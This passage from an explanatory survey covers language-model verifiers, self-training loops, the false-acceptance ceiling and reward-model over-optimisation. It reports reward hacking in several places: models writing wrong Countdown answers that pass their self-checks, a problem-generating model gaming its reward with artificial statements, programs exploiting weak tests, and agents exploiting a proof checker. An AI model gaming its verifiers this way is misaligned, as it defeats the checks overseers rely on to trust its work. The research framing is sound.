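### Combining weak verifiers

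Two verifiers that make different mistakes can be more useful together than either is alone. Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed several of their scoring methods. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 on word problems, the gaps from three methods were 2.4, 2.5 and 2.1 points, and requiring answers to pass all three raised the gap to 3.7. But the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 still lost more than 5 points when it combined its misleading "Correct" scores with those from the other two methods.

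Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver that combines 33 verifiers, some reward models and some ordinary language models acting as judges. The verifiers varied widely in accuracy, so Weaver gives more weight to the better ones. Identifying those is difficult because there are hardly any known correct answers to check the verifiers against.

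Weaver estimates this from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose that each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, that their errors are independent, and that all of them beat a coin toss. If verifier i is accurate with probability qᵢ, let mᵢ = 2qᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge. Verifiers i and j then agree with probability

(1 + mᵢmⱼ)/2

Suppose the first and second verifiers agree on 74 percent of answers, the first and third on 58 percent, and the second and third on 56 percent. The products of their m values are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives m₁² = 0.64, so m₁ is 0.8 and the first verifier is 90 percent accurate. The second and third are 80 and 60 percent accurate. With weights based on these accuracies, the first verifier's vote counts for more than the other two combined.

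Weaver's own calculation is more general because it allows each verifier to have different error rates on right and wrong answers. It also uses labels for about 1 percent of the questions to estimate how often the generator is right.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B and compared ways of choosing one. MATH500 is a set of maths problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions:

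| How the answer was chosen | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| Llama checks its own answers | 78.1% | 43.1% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| Perfect verifier | 98.6% | 81.0% |

Having Llama check 100 of its own answers and pick one was hardly better than taking the first. Across four sets of questions, Weaver raised average accuracy from 68.4 to 87.7 percent, while a perfect verifier would have reached 91.9. A model with 400 million parameters, trained to copy Weaver's scores, kept about 98 percent of Weaver's accuracy while using a small fraction of the compute.

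Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" to mean the difference between coverage and the accuracy a system achieves. Weaver leaves a gap of 4.2 points by this measure, and a smaller gap is better. Song and colleagues use the term for the improvement gained through selection, so a larger gap is better in their sense.

GPQA Diamond and two of the other three test sets are multiple-choice, so on most questions Weaver only had to recognise the right option from a short list. It had more trouble on harder contest problems where few of the samples were correct. The independence assumption is also doubtful. If several verifiers tend to make the same mistake, they will agree even when they are wrong, and the calculation will treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

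### Verifiers trained to find flaws in proofs

A proof in ordinary mathematical prose cannot be checked against an answer key, and its conclusion can be correct even if its reasoning is wrong. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often marked their own invalid proofs as correct. The researchers believed these models had no generation-verification gap for proofs, so they tried to create one through training.

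The researchers first had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 0 for fatally flawed, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 1 for complete. They then rewarded a verifier for predicting those scores. But the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors it listed, so they added a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the alleged errors existed and justified the score. By the meta-verifier's own ratings, the quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate.

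The generator still tended to approve its own proofs even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws in them. Shao and colleagues therefore based part of its reward on how accurately it judged its own proof, so that reporting an error earned a higher reward than falsely claiming success. As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the researchers used more computation on checking to keep finding them. By the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier had entirely replaced human scoring of new proofs.

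On the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. If each check has a 30 percent chance of finding a certain flaw and the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is about one in ten billion. But if the model can't detect the flaw, more checks don't help. And if just 2 percent of checks raised a false alarm, a perfect proof would pass all 64 only 27 percent of the time, which is a good reason to penalise invented errors.

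Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It checked its own prose proofs, without a formal proof checker. Its Putnam score beat every human contestant's, but the contestants worked under a time limit and the problem setters already had solutions, so the result did not go beyond what humans can do.

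## Training on the answers that pass

Selection and search leave the model unchanged, so solving one problem doesn't make it better at the next. If developers train the model on the answers that passed, it can learn to produce such answers directly and will need fewer attempts next time. This training is called distillation.

### The loop

The procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a large collection.
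2. The verifier checks every answer.
3. The developers keep the answers that pass and discard the rest.
4. They train the model to make the kept answers more likely.
5. They start again with the new model.

Suppose a model solves one kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, so it needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of a solution. If training raises its success rate to 1 in 100, it needs only about 300. The same training might raise its success rate on harder problems from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. With 30,000 attempts at each harder problem, the old model would solve about a quarter of them, and the new one would solve 95 percent. Those solutions then go into the next round of training.

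For this to work, training on problems a model has solved must help it solve ones it hasn't. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The task is to work out who is a knight and who is a knave from what they say, and it gets harder with more people. The researchers trained a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters on puzzles with two or three people, marking its answers against the true solutions. Its accuracy rose from 62 to 78 percent on puzzles of that size, and from 10 to 21 percent on puzzles with six to eight people, which it had not trained on.

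The loop has had several names. Expert iteration dates from 2017 work on the board game Hex, in which a tree search found strong moves and a neural network learned to play them without the search. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) applied the idea to written reasoning in 2022. The model trained on any reasoning that reached the known answer. When it failed, it received the answer as a hint and tried to write reasoning that led there. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the simplest version, the model learns to imitate the answers that passed.

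In *Lean-STaR* (2024), a model wrote informal thoughts before each step of a formal proof and trained on the proofs that Lean accepted, which helped raise its score on a standard test from 30.3 to 36.1 percent. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes a larger version, Goedel-Prover, whose developers trained a sequence of provers, each on the proofs that earlier ones had found.

### What one round gains

Song and colleagues give a lower limit on the improvement from one round:

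J(fₜ₊₁) − J(fₜ) ≥ GV-gap(fₜ, g) − ε

Here fₜ is the generator in round t, g is the verifier, and ε is the training error, the largest possible difference in average quality between the new model's answers and the filtered answers. Filtering raises average quality by the GV-gap, so training on the filtered answers raises the model's average quality by at least the gap minus ε.

Take a model that answers 20 percent of questions correctly and a verifier that passes 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 16 right ones and 32 wrong ones pass, so a third of the kept answers are correct. If training loses two points each round and the verifier stays equally accurate, three rounds go as follows:

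| Round | Accuracy before | Accuracy of kept answers | GV-gap, in points | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 13.3 | 31.3% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 47.7% | 16.4 | 45.7% |
| 3 | 45.7% | 62.7% | 17.0 | 60.7% |

Accuracy triples even though the verifier is mediocre. But a real verifier may make the same mistakes every time, always accepting certain wrong answers and rejecting others. After one round of perfect training, the model would write only answers that this verifier accepts, so the GV-gap would be zero and accuracy would stay at 33 percent in every later round.

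### Saturation when a model checks itself

Song and colleagues ran the loop on Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using each model as its own verifier. On the GSM8K word problems, the GV-gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it did not last noticeably longer in larger models. When the 7-billion-parameter model selected answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", the gap disappeared after one round.

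The two smallest models improved by more than their GV-gap in the first round. Song and colleagues attribute the excess to the models learning the required answer format, so a higher score after training does not always mean better reasoning.

The 7-billion-parameter model also lost variety. Its pass@k rose over the rounds when k was small but fell when k was large. Its typical answer improved, but it could no longer solve some problems that it had previously solved once in many attempts. For anyone trying to surpass the best human performance, that loss outweighs the gain, because successes at that level are likely to be rare.

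### Sharpening

Self-training can improve a model without outside information, possibly because the model has useful knowledge that ordinary sampling doesn't bring out. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the improvement as sharpening, in which training moves probability towards the answers the model already rates most highly.

Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60 percent of the time and method B 40 percent. Method A leads to three different answers, each with a total probability of 20 percent. Method B nearly always leads to the same answer, with a total probability of 36 percent. If the model picks the most likely option at each step, it will choose method A and end up with one of the 20 percent answers. Finding the most probable complete answer is NP-hard in the worst case, but calculating the probability of a given answer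 is easy. The model can therefore sample several answers, pick the most probable, and learn through training to write it directly.

Sharpening only helps if the answers the model rates highest are good and the model produces them often enough for them to be found. If its top-rated answer appears once in 1,000 samples, finding it takes about 1,000 samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, methods that only sample answers and look up their probabilities can't avoid needing more samples when top-rated answers are rarer, though reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers sometimes can.

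He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse a version that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote. If the majority answer has probability p, training fully on that reward changes its probability to

p′ = p·r / (p·r + 1 − p)

The number r is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly the training follows the reward. Suppose r is 2, and the model starts by giving a wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the right one 35 percent. After three rounds, it gives the wrong answer 84 percent of the time and the right one only 9 percent. The chance that ten attempts include the right answer drops from 99 to 62 percent. Coverage may have fallen this way in the experiments by Song and colleagues. A proof by He and colleagues shows that the model converges on its initial majority answer, provided that this answer remains the majority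 answer and becomes more likely in every round.

They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in this way on about 17,000 maths problems. At first it kept up with a copy trained on the true answers. Then its answers increasingly agreed with one another while its accuracy fell. All five kinds of self-generated reward led to a decline, and careful tuning only delayed it. One reward produced answers that were too short, and two others produced repetitive text. In a separate test on 25 individual problems, training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct in three cases and only made the model more confident in the other 22.

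Smaller training sets were safer, and with 128 problems or fewer the model stayed stable for the whole experiment. Training on 32 problems where nearly every majority answer was wrong even improved its accuracy on other contest problems. Sharpening can apparently carry over from problems where a model's most common answer is wrong to problems where it is right.

A self-check can also keep working if it involves a calculation. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking an answer takes simple arithmetic. When He and colleagues had models check their own Countdown answers during training, the accuracy of the checks dropped at first, apparently because the models had learned to write wrong answers that passed. It then recovered and stayed above 50 percent, while the share of correct answers kept rising. A version of the model already trained to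 follow instructions improved from just over 60 percent to over 80 percent. The models again received no outside information, but doing the arithmetic can reveal a mistake that the model missed when it wrote the answer.

### Where solver and verifier meet

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe saturation with equations borrowed from physics. Uₛ is the model's uncertainty about the answers it writes, and Uᵥ is its uncertainty about the ones it selects after checking. Lower values are better. In the simplest form, the difference between them drives both down:

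dUₛ/dt = −α(Uₛ − Uᵥ)  and  dUᵥ/dt = −β(Uₛ − Uᵥ)

The constant α is larger than β, so the solver catches up with the verifier. The gap shrinks exponentially and both values level off. For example, if Uₛ starts at 10, Uᵥ starts at 8, and α is twice β, the two meet at 6. If Uᵥ starts at 9 instead, they meet at 8. A model that begins with a larger advantage in checking therefore ends up better at solving.

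Exponential curves fitted the training runs of several models well. But these curves track the probability a model assigns to its own answers, so a model that came to assign more probability to wrong answers would also appear to improve. Sun and colleagues also added a limited amount of checking by a stronger model, which improved the final result. The stage at which they added it made little difference.

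### The distance to training with true labels

Qi and colleagues measured how much a model loses by relying on its own verdicts. They had their Gemma model judge each of its answers several times, kept the clear passes and clear failures, and trained it to prefer the passes. They then repeated the training with verdicts based on the true solutions. The model started at 31.0 percent accuracy on the full range of puzzles, and the best results for each kind of training were:

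| Training | With its own verdicts | With true solutions |
|---|---|---|
| One round, on puzzles with 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Two rounds, on 2–3 and then 4–5 people | 44.8% | 53.3% |

The model's own verdicts produced about 60 percent as much improvement as the true solutions. Three rounds of self-training on the smallest puzzles brought the model to only 44.1 percent. When Qi and colleagues followed a single round of self-training with a round that used the true solutions, the model reached 53.2 percent, so it could still learn a lot that it wasn't learning from its own verdicts.

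The benefit also depended on the size of the model. Self-training raised a 1-billion-parameter model from 7.8 to 8.4 percent at best, and most settings made the model worse. A 12-billion-parameter model that also criticised and revised its answers rose from 47.5 to 52.8 percent. This was close to the 53.6 percent it reached after one round of training on true solutions, without revision.

Qi and colleagues estimate that a model needs an initial accuracy of about 30 percent on these puzzles before self-training helps much. They base this mainly on comparing the smallest model, which started at 8 percent, with the next one, which started at 31 percent, so the true threshold could be anywhere in between. The threshold may also vary by task and model family, since other researchers have reported gains for models with only 1.5 billion parameters.

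Gains were smaller on more varied problems. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8 to 77.4 percent on MATH500 after training on 20,000 reasoning problems, many without answers that a program could check. Qi and colleagues also found that self-training raised single-attempt success but left pass@32 largely unchanged, as expected under the sharpening account.

### What an outside verifier adds

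A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how often the model writes it. If a model writes a wrong proof 40 percent of the time and a right one 35 percent of the time, training on the majority vote reinforces the wrong proof, while training on the proofs Lean accepts reinforces the right one.

For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail verdict, measured in bits, is

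H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

If an answer passes with probability p, the verdict provides an average of one bit of information when p is one half and about 0.011 bits when p is 1 in 1,000. When p is 0 or 1, the verdict is certain in advance and provides no information.

The GV-gap also behaves differently when the verifier passes every right answer and no wrong ones. All the kept answers are then correct, so if the model's chance p of solving a problem is above zero, the gap on that problem is 1 − p. The model can't close this gap by learning the verifier's mistakes, because there are none. The loop can continue until the model either solves a problem every time or has no chance of solving it. A proof checker or test suite, unlike an answer key, can also train the model on problems that nobody has solved yet.

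Coverage grew in *OptProver* (2026), where two rounds of expert iteration on optimisation theorems raised a 7-billion-parameter prover from 13 to 29 percent on pass@1 and from 32 to 50 percent on pass@32. The original model had seen little of this kind of mathematics, so some of the gain probably came from learning its definitions. Training the model to prefer steps that led to a proof over invalid steps and dead ends from the search raised the scores further, to 38 and 55 percent. The first round of expert iteration brought the largest improvement, and later rounds added less and less because most of the remaining problems were hard.

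### Problems with no successes

Even with a perfect verifier, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. *Compile to Compress* (2026) gets more successes by having the model revise its failed proofs until one passes or the budget runs out. The model is then trained on both the successful repairs and the proofs that passed the first time. Its mistakes change as it improves, so it has to keep practising repairs on new ones.

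Another approach is to write easier problems that lead towards the unsolved ones. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this with three copies of a 7-billion-parameter prover and 3,323 problems stated in Lean. One copy, the Conjecturer, writes a simpler problem related to each unsolved one. Another, the Solver, attempts both, and Lean checks the proofs. The Conjecturer earns a reward for problems that the Solver solves only some of the time. The third copy, the Guide, reduces that reward if the new problem is irrelevant or needlessly complicated.

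The system ran for 200 rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning had left 1,346 of the problems unsolved after 4 million attempts, and the new system solved almost 10 percent of those after 8 million. The comparison overstates the advantage because Bailey and colleagues chose these problems after ordinary reinforcement learning had failed on them, but it shows that stepping stones can lead to solutions that repeated attempts had not found. Using fitted curves, they estimated that the system's eventual share of solved problems would be 7 percent higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The system also solved more of the problems than a model with 671 billion parameters, though the larger model had only four attempts at each.

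### Lost variety and poor new problems

Even with Lean as the verifier, training can make a model's attempts too similar. When Bailey and colleagues trained the Solver with a common reinforcement learning method, it soon gave nearly the same answer each time it tried a problem. It then solved most problems on every attempt or on none, so the verdicts carried little information and the Conjecturer stopped learning. The researchers avoided this by training the Solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time.

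New problems can also run out or become less useful. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training the Conjecturer, the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the Conjecturer wrote. When they kept training the Conjecturer but removed the Guide, it learned to earn rewards with long, artificial statements. More than 80 percent of these were chains of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10 percent of the original problems. The Solver had many more problems it could learn from but solved slightly fewer of the original ones, with its fitted solve rate levelling off at 65.5 percent without the Guide and 67.1 percent with it. A Conjecturer that never saw the unsolved problems did not help.

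Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, give conditions under which the number of theorems a system can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two of them if any prover of the kind they study would have about the same success with both. A prover that has learned one theorem then has a good chance of proving its neighbours. The result assumes that the network is well connected, meaning that for every finite set of theorems, at least a fixed fraction of the set's links lead out of it. It also rests on some assumptions about how well training generalises.

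But a prover could achieve this growth by proving endless variations on one arithmetic exercise. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of those the prover already knows, and propose choosing new problems that increase this count. Whether real mathematics is well connected in their sense is an open question. Some famous problems may have no easier neighbours that a conjecturer could find. In that case, training on more theorems elsewhere in the network would not help the system solve them.

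## Verifiers that accept wrong answers

A sound proof checker can support a search of any length, because every proof it accepts is correct. Most verifiers accept some wrong answers, because test suites miss cases and reward models and human reviewers make mistakes. The harm from these errors depends on how often the generator is right, so a verifier that works well on easy tasks can be nearly useless on hard ones.

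### The share of accepted answers that are right

Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and t the chance that the verifier passes a right answer. Let f be the false acceptance rate, the chance that the verifier passes a wrong answer. A share pt of all attempts are then right and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. Among the accepted answers, the share that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

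Suppose t is 100 percent and f is 1 percent. If p is 10 percent, 1,000 attempts produce 100 right answers and 9 wrong ones that pass, so about 92 percent of the accepted answers are right. If p is 1 in 10,000, a million attempts produce 100 right answers and 9,999 wrong ones that pass, so only about 1 percent are right. The table gives the share for other values, with t still at 100 percent:

| Generator's success rate p | f = 1% | f = 0.01% | f = 1 in a million |
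|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

For 99 percent of accepted answers to be right, f, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, has to be about a hundredth of p, the share of the generator's attempts that are right. Harder tasks lower p, so they need a verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers. If a generator beats the human frontier once in a million attempts, its verifier can accept only about one in every 100 million wrong answers.

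More samples don't help, because right and wrong acceptances grow in proportion. Iyengar (2026) proves this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers. Its chance of returning a right answer after n attempts is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the chance that an attempt passes. With p at 1 in 10,000 and f at 1 percent, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 64 percent after 100 attempts and nearly 100 percent after 500. From then on, the system is right about 1 percent of the time, while pass@k keeps climbing towards 100 percent.

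False acceptances can go unnoticed in a short trial. Iyengar shows that they lower the success rate by at most n × f, where n is the number of attempts and f is the verifier's false-acceptance rate. If f is 1 in a million, they lower the success rate of a 1,000-attempt run by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the verifier looks perfect. A run of ten million attempts with the same verifier could fail almost completely.

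A verifier that accepts mostly wrong answers can still be useful if a better check follows it. In the example with 1 right attempt in 10,000, the verifier reduces 10,000 attempts to about 101 candidates, one of them right on average. An expert who can recognise the right answer may have time to read that many. The ceiling applies to a system that has no better check.

This limit also applies to training. If developers trained a model on the accepted answers in that example, 99 percent of the training data would be wrong. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward has the same limit. As developers relax the penalty for departing from the original model, the best policy's answers approach the same mixture of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

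### Checking the same answer several times

One remedy is to check each answer more than once. If three independent checks each pass 1 percent of wrong answers, all three will pass only one wrong answer in a million. With p at 1 in 10,000, a second check raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 1 percent to 50 percent, and a third raises it to 99 percent.

But checks tend to miss the same errors. Suppose one wrong answer in 1,000 has a flaw that no check can detect, and each check passes the other wrong answers 0.9 percent of the time by chance. Each check alone still has a false acceptance rate of about 1 percent. Three checks together pass slightly more than one wrong answer in 1,000, so only 9 percent of accepted answers are right. Adding a hundred more checks would hardly change this.

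Verifiers often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to MATH500 problems, each judged by eight language models. On average, a judge accepted about half of them. At least six of the eight judges accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases, compared with about 15 percent expected if their errors were independent.

Taking a majority vote among judges can therefore reinforce a mistake, because it makes any answer that most judges favour more likely to be accepted, right or wrong. Iyengar proves that extra votes raise the ceiling only if they reduce the ratio of f to t. On MATH500, going from one judge's verdict to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, and the system's success rate barely changed. On graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter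 fewer wrong answers than a single judge, and the success rate with 64 samples rose by 4.8 points.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of overlap, which Bay and Yearick apply to repeated samples from one model. The same algebra covers repeated checks. If the verdicts of any two checks have correlation ρ, the average of k verdicts is as precise as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

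independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.25, eight checks are worth fewer than three independent ones, and a thousand are worth fewer than four.

An error rate measured on one set of questions may also be wrong for another. In Iyengar's data, judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty. A forecast based on average error rates predicted that the majority vote would gain 10.0 points on the science questions, about twice the actual gain. This matters a good deal at the human frontier, where nobody has a set of solved problems of the same difficulty on which to measure f.

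### The ceiling in coding tests

The best-known measurements of the ceiling come from programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks with a few tests for each. They used these tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct only if it also passed a much longer list of tests that other researchers had written for the same task. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

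One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded every number down to an integer. The program passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the longer set of tests.

For each model, Stroebl and colleagues calculated how often a program that passed the original tests was correct. This is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited attempts. For several weaker models, it was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so those models could never match it by resampling. Scoring programs with the same tests that selected them, as Brown and colleagues did on SWE-bench, would have hidden this limit.

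The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Under the acceptance formula, weak models' low p could explain this. Stroebl and colleagues write that such models also tend to produce fragile programs that exploit the tests' limitations, but Iyengar's measurements favor the explanation based on p. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed was 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent for GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs probably fail only in unusual cases, which a short list of tests is likely to miss.

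For example, if a weak model has a p of 5 percent and an f of 1.5 percent, about 78 percent of its accepted programs are right. A strong model with a p of 85 percent and an f of 31 percent reaches 95 percent, although its wrong programs pass about twenty times as often. A developer who upgrades the generator therefore has to measure f again, because it depends on both the generator and the verifier.

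Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave a right program a value of 1, a wrong one that passed a penalty of up to 8, and no program a value of zero, with no penalty for computation. The best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four models shown from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

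Programs accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct because, as with coverage, those attempts mostly go to hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their results for Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58 percent of tasks are easy and the generator solves them 87 percent of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13 percent of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. A program that passes on the first attempt has an 84 percent chance of being correct. The chance falls to 58 percent if the first attempt fails and the second passes, and to 42 percent if only the third passes. If accepting an incorrect program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average.

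These results are strong evidence against resampling as a substitute for a better model when people will use the output unchecked. They are weaker evidence about attempts on open problems, because somebody who claims a record will usually examine the winning candidate closely. A false alarm then wastes a few hours of checking instead of putting a bug in working software. The effect also came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

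### How to raise the ceiling

The formula is easier to use when written as odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones:

odds among accepted answers = p/(1 − p) × t/f

The share of accepted answers that are right depends on the verifier only through the ratio t/f. A verifier can therefore reject most right answers and still be excellent, as long as it rejects wrong ones even more thoroughly. Suppose 1 in 10,000 attempts is right (p), and a very strict verifier passes 1 percent of right answers (t) and one wrong answer in 100 million (f). The ratio is a million, so 99 percent of accepted answers are right. However, a success now takes about a million attempts on average, compared with 10,000 for a verifier that passes every right answer. More attempts can make up for false rejections, but they don't reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

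If the verifier gives graded scores, the user can make it stricter by raising the pass mark. Dorner and colleagues showed that as the pass mark rises, accuracy approaches a limit set by the ratio t/f among the very highest scores. Accuracy reaches 100 percent only if some right answers score higher than every wrong one. Best-of-n approaches the same limit as n grows. Before the limit, sampling until an answer clears a fixed mark is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of attempts, provided a higher score always means a higher chance of being right.

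How strict a verifier should be depends on how many attempts are available. Iyengar tested this with a coding agent that fixed real software bugs and a language model that judged its patches. With a single attempt, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of fixed bugs from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some good patches and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. The best results came from using no verifier with one attempt, a lenient verifier with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

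A trial of best-of-n with a hundred samples is not a safe basis for planning a search with a million. On one GSM8K question, Dorner and colleagues found that accuracy was almost the same with different verifiers for up to three samples, but differed with more. They prove that without further assumptions, early results are compatible with any eventual outcome from complete failure to perfect accuracy. Accuracy with few samples depends on how the verifier scores ordinary answers, while accuracy as the number of samples grows depends on how many of the few highest-scoring answers are correct.

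A verifier can also reject more wrong answers by calculating instead of judging. *T1* (2025) adds checks by outside tools to the verifiers of small language models. It proves that rejecting more wrong answers always makes best-of-n more accurate in a simple case where the generator is right half the time. Adding a different kind of check should help more than adding another judge, because it is less likely to miss the same errors.

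Even a verifier that combines many others can do poorly on a new set of questions. Iyengar selected answers by their Weaver scores, which merge the verdicts of many weak verifiers. This gave 86 to 93 percent accuracy on MATH500, compared with about 81 percent from accepting answers that judges passed. On 646 science questions, with answers from an older Llama model, accuracy was about 43 percent, which was worse than using a single judge.

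### Selecting for the verifier's errors

If a verifier's scores contain errors, the candidate that best-of-n keeps is likely to be good and also likely to be overrated.

Suppose a verifier's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Then, on average, error accounts for half of any candidate's lead over the mean score. With a perfect verifier, the best of a million samples is about 4.9 standard deviations above average. With the noisy verifier, the top-scoring sample's true quality is only about 3.4 standard deviations above average, which a perfect verifier would achieve with about 2,000 samples.

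This kind of error wastes samples, but more samples still improve the true result. With a few large errors, adding samples can make the result worse. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but contains something that earns it the top score. The chance that such an answer appears and is selected is about 1 percent with 100 samples, and it is nearly certain with 100,000. As samples are added, true quality rises at first because the system picks better ordinary answers, then collapses even as the top score keeps rising.

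This is called over-optimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dorner and colleagues show that, when answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n can get worse with more samples only if a higher score sometimes means a lower chance of being right. The effect also occurs outside open-ended writing. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K rose and then fell as the number of samples grew.

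### Measured curves

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need the true quality of a huge number of answers, which would be very expensive to get from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then selected answers with the smaller models. The true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed

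true score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's original distribution, and the constants α and β depend on the verifier. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The score peaks when d is α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs were barely better than chance. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d), and the model had to move much further from its original distribution to get the same improvement.

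Gao and colleagues think ordinary noise explains why the true score grew more slowly than the verifier's score. They think the true score eventually fell because stronger selection picks answers that look less like those the verifier was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the verifier may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that could deliberately manipulate a verifier, which their own models were too weak to do. In September 2026, Google DeepMind reported that 14 of 100 AI agents working on mathematical problems had exploited a weakness in the program that checked their proofs (Clark, *Import AI 472*). A verifier's false acceptance rate on honest mistakes is a poor predictor of its rate against a generator that searches for weak spots.

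Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable result depends on the amount of training data. In their theoretical model, the true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the verifier learns from M comparisons between pairs. The improvement over an average answer is then at most

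σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2rM)))

K is the KL divergence that the system may use, and r is the share of possible answers that are relevant to the task. Once K exceeds the second term, further selection gains nothing. More data raises this limit very slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by less than 40 percent.

They tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and smaller reward models as verifiers, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each verifier chose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The best true score closely followed the square root of log M, although for the smallest verifier a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The theory treats comparisons as information only about the answers compared, but real reward models also learn general features of good answers, and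 with the right features they might do better than the limit.

### Stopping early and staying close to the prior

If the true score peaks and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop near the peak by drawing fewer samples or ending training sooner. Finding the peak requires some measurements of true quality, but far fewer than using them to select every answer.

Developers can also penalise a model for moving away from its original distribution. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping. It ended the movement sooner but did not raise the true score at any given distance, though the researchers suspected that other training settings might give a different result. Aouad and colleagues' rule for how far to go is to let K grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. For best-of-n, where K is close to log n − 1, n should therefore grow roughly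 in proportion to the number of comparisons.

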